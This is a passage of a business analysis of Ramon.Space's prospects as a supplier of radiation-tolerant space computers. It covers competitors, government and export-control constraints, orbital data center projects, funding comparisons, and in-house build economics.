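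In 2024, Ramon.Space and the American software company Radisys agreed to jointly develop a product that runs Radisys's 5G software on Ramon.Space's computers. It is meant to support either a full base station in orbit or a split one, which should help because operators haven't settled on one design. The agreement is not an order, however.

The largest companies in this market are the least likely to buy from Ramon.Space. SpaceX designs its own phone satellites. Its competitor AST SpaceMobile has designed its own chip and keeps the base station on the ground. Phone service from space could therefore grow quickly without bringing Ramon.Space many customers. Operators with a few hundred satellites and no chip designers are better prospects. Timing is also a problem, because Shabtai expects these changes to become apparent over the next five years and the new money will probably last three or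 four.

### Governments that want their own systems

Shabtai's third argument has the most money behind it. European Spaceflight's *SES Awards OHB €1 billion for IRIS2 MEO Satellites* reports that the European Union is building IRIS², a secure communications network with a budget of €15.6 billion, and that SES has ordered 18 satellite platforms for it from the German manufacturer OHB for almost €1 billion. In the announcement of the OneWeb order, a Eutelsat manager said Ramon.Space's technology was helping to prepare for a design in line with IRIS².

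But a government that wants independence from foreign suppliers may not want to rely on an Israeli company. The EU regulation behind IRIS² allows the European Commission to limit security-sensitive contracts, with exceptions, to companies that are established in the EU and not controlled from outside it. Ramon.Space's planned center in Germany would help with the first condition but not the second. American rules on foreign ownership can also restrict the classified work its US business does.

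Politics can also rule out a supplier that meets the legal conditions. In 2025, Slovenia banned arms trade with Israel and Spain canceled contracts for Israeli-designed weapons because of the war in Gaza. Such objections would make a processor harder to sell for a military network than for civilian internet service. The OneWeb order is good evidence that they aren't decisive for civilian service, because Eutelsat signed it during the war even though the French and British governments were both shareholders.

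Export controls add delay and uncertainty. Israel licenses exports of military equipment and of some civilian technology with military uses. It largely follows the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries. The list covers chips designed to withstand at least 500 krad of radiation. The RC64 was meant to withstand at least 300 krad, so it may fall below that threshold, but the list also has other radiation criteria and separate entries for spacecraft equipment.

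Being outside the United States can help Ramon.Space sell to European satellite makers, which often prefer parts free of American export rules because those rules can limit where they sell the finished satellite. Ramon.Space will have to protect this advantage as it hires engineers in Colorado, since technology developed in the United States normally comes under American controls.

### Rival suppliers of space computers

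BAE Systems, the British defense company, has the best-known record in space. Its radiation-hardened RAD750 processor runs the main computers of NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers and the James Webb Space Telescope. Microchip makes NASA's new space processor under a $50 million contract awarded in 2022, and the American manufacturer Moog has announced a single-board computer that uses it. Frontgrade is both a partner and a rival, because its Swedish subsidiary sells the GR712RC, which uses Ramon's technology, as well as newer processors of its own.

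These companies mostly sell chips and boards for controlling spacecraft, while Ramon.Space sells complete computers for storing and processing data. They compete with Ramon.Space most directly when a satellite maker considers buying a processor and building the rest of the computer itself. BAE, Microchip and Moog can also fund a new product with money from their other businesses, which Ramon.Space can't do.

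Nvidia is probably the more dangerous competitor. It now offers Jetson modules for onboard processing, software for analyzing satellite images, and a larger system, Kyber Galaxy, for orbital data centers. Kyber Galaxy tolerates radiation and can recover from single-event effects, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Partners With SpaceX On 'Kyber Galaxy' Orbital AI System* (2026). Surviving radiation has been Ramon.Space's specialty for 22 years. Nvidia hasn't yet shown how well its protection works over years in orbit, but its customers can use software their engineers already know.

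### Orbital data center projects

The main projects differ in where their data come from, which determines how directly they compete with Ramon.Space.

| Project | In orbit by December 2026 | Next step or long-term plan | Main source of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's Starmind | None | First satellite in late 2027, up to 1 million authorized | Earth |
| Starcloud | At least one satellite, with an Nvidia H100 | 200 kW satellites, eventually 88,000 in all | Earth and space |
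| Google's Suncatcher | Prototype with four TPUs | Laser link between two satellites | Earth |
| Axiom Space | Two data center nodes | Larger cloud service in orbit | Space |
| Kepler Communications | About 40 Nvidia processors on 10 satellites | More relay satellites with computers | Space |
| China's Three-Body constellation | At least 12 satellites | About 2,800 satellites | Space |
| Ramon.Space and Ingrasys | No announced flight | Prototype in 2027 | Space |

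Starmind has received the most attention. In November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites' use of radio, authorized up to a million Starmind satellites. The agency is still reviewing other companies' proposals, according to *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (David, 2026). The planned satellites are 70 to 75 meters in size, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). Elon Musk expects the first in the fourth quarter of 2027 and a larger deployment in 2028, according to *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (Channel Insider, 2026).

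SpaceX's FCC license is not evidence of demand. The FCC often requires satellite operators to post a bond, which they forfeit if they miss their launch deadlines. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) points out that the FCC required no bond from SpaceX and set the first deadline in 2033. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work at Viasat, a competitor that opposed the application, so he may be biased, but his launch comparison is easy to check. SpaceX says its goal requires thousands of Starship flights a year, and regulators have cleared about 145.

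Axiom and Kepler are closer competitors to Ramon.Space's planned data center. Axiom says on its web page *Orbital Data Centers* that its nodes will store and process data for satellites and other spacecraft. The nodes launched on January 11, 2026, with Kepler's first group of laser relay satellites. In March, The Journal of Space Commerce described Kepler's 40 processors as the largest computing cluster in orbit. Sophia Space is testing its software on Kepler's satellites, according to Nexithon Technologies.

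Kepler has an advantage because its satellites already relay data for other spacecraft. A customer can use the same laser link to send pictures to the ground or have them processed on the way. If Ramon.Space's prototype flies in 2027, Kepler and Axiom will have at least a year's head start with customers. China's Three-Body constellation, launched in May 2025, also processes data from space, but American and European governments are unlikely to become customers.

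A company can plan an enormous fleet without having raised much money. The startup Orbital wants to launch more than 100,000 satellites and has raised $5 million, according to ISS Tracker's *Orbital raises $5 million to join orbital data center race*.

### How $124 million compares

Ramon.Space's round is large for the company but smaller than several others in the industry this year.

| Company | Amount raised | Compared with Ramon.Space | Reported valuation |
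|---|---|---|---|
| CesiumAstro | $730 million | 5.9 times | Above $4.5 billion |
| Cowboy Space | $275 million | 2.2 times | Not compared |
| Starcloud (August extension) | $250 million | 2.0 times | $2.3 billion |
| Ramon.Space | $124 million | 1.0 | Not published |

Jewett (2026) reported in *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation* that Starcloud raised the extension five months after the original round and more than doubled its valuation. If the $2.3 billion includes the new money, the investors got about 11 percent of the company. Starcloud was founded in 2024 and has far less flight heritage than Ramon.Space, so its investors are paying mainly for the chance that orbital data centers become a huge business.

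An operator needs more money than a supplier because it has to build and launch satellites before it can sell any computing. Starcloud is designing a three-ton satellite with 200 kW of power. A rough estimate uses $25,600 per kW for chips, $2,000 per kg for construction and $1,500 per kg for launch:

chips: 200 × $25,600 ≈ $5.1 million

construction: 3,000 × $2,000 = $6 million

launch: 3,000 × $1,500 = $4.5 million

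The 88,000 satellites Starcloud proposes would cost almost $1.4 trillion at about $15.6 million each. ISS Tracker put Starcloud's funding at about $200 million before the August extension, so the company has now raised about $450 million. That is enough for about 29 satellites, if none of it goes to salaries or ground stations. Starcloud is waiting for Starship to make launches cheaper, but it would still have to pay for chips and construction even if launches were free.

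A supplier pays for engineers, a factory and test equipment, but its customers pay for the satellites and rockets, and often pay the supplier partly in advance. Ramon.Space can therefore do much more with $124 million than an operator could, but it earns less if the market grows quickly. It receives a single payment of about $1 million for each OneWeb computer, while Eutelsat can collect fees from users for years.

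CesiumAstro, which has made communications equipment and satellites for other companies, now plans to operate its own AI network of 737 satellites, according to *CesiumAstro raises $730M and plans a 737-satellite AI network* (Dina, 2026). The $730 million comes to about $1 million per satellite, which is unlikely to cover building and launching them all. Ramon.Space would face the same problem if it decided to own its data centers instead of selling the equipment.

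### If the largest operators build their own

Designing a computer costs about the same whether the operator needs ten or ten thousand, so a larger fleet makes designing one in-house more attractive. The fleet size at which it starts to pay is:

satellites = design cost ÷ (supplier's price − operator's own cost per computer)

Suppose an operator could design a computer for $60 million and then make each one for $400,000, while a supplier charges $1 million per computer. With one computer per satellite, the operator would break even at 100 satellites. It should buy from the supplier if it needs only 70, as in the OneWeb order, but it would save $540 million by making its own for 1,000.

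This limits how far Ramon.Space can grow with any one customer, since a successful customer eventually has a reason to leave. Lowering the price to $500,000 would help by raising the break-even point in the example to 600 satellites. That is a good reason to spend the new money on production, as long as costs fall faster than prices.

The largest operators make their own AI processors or have already chosen other suppliers. Google uses its own TPUs. Nvidia (2026) announced in August that SpaceX's first Starmind satellite would use an adapted version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, and the two companies designed Kyber Galaxy together. Ramon.Space could still sell storage, networking or control equipment for use with these processors, but SpaceX has the engineers to make that equipment too.

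Nvidia also says that Kyber Galaxy will let its partners process data closer to satellite sensors. If SpaceX rented out Starmind for that purpose, it would not only decline to buy Ramon.Space's computers but also compete with the company's planned data center. The OneWeb contract would be unaffected. Ramon.Space could still sell to governments and operators of medium-sized fleets, but in the example above they would buy hundreds of computers a year at most, too few to keep a factory built for tens of thousands busy.
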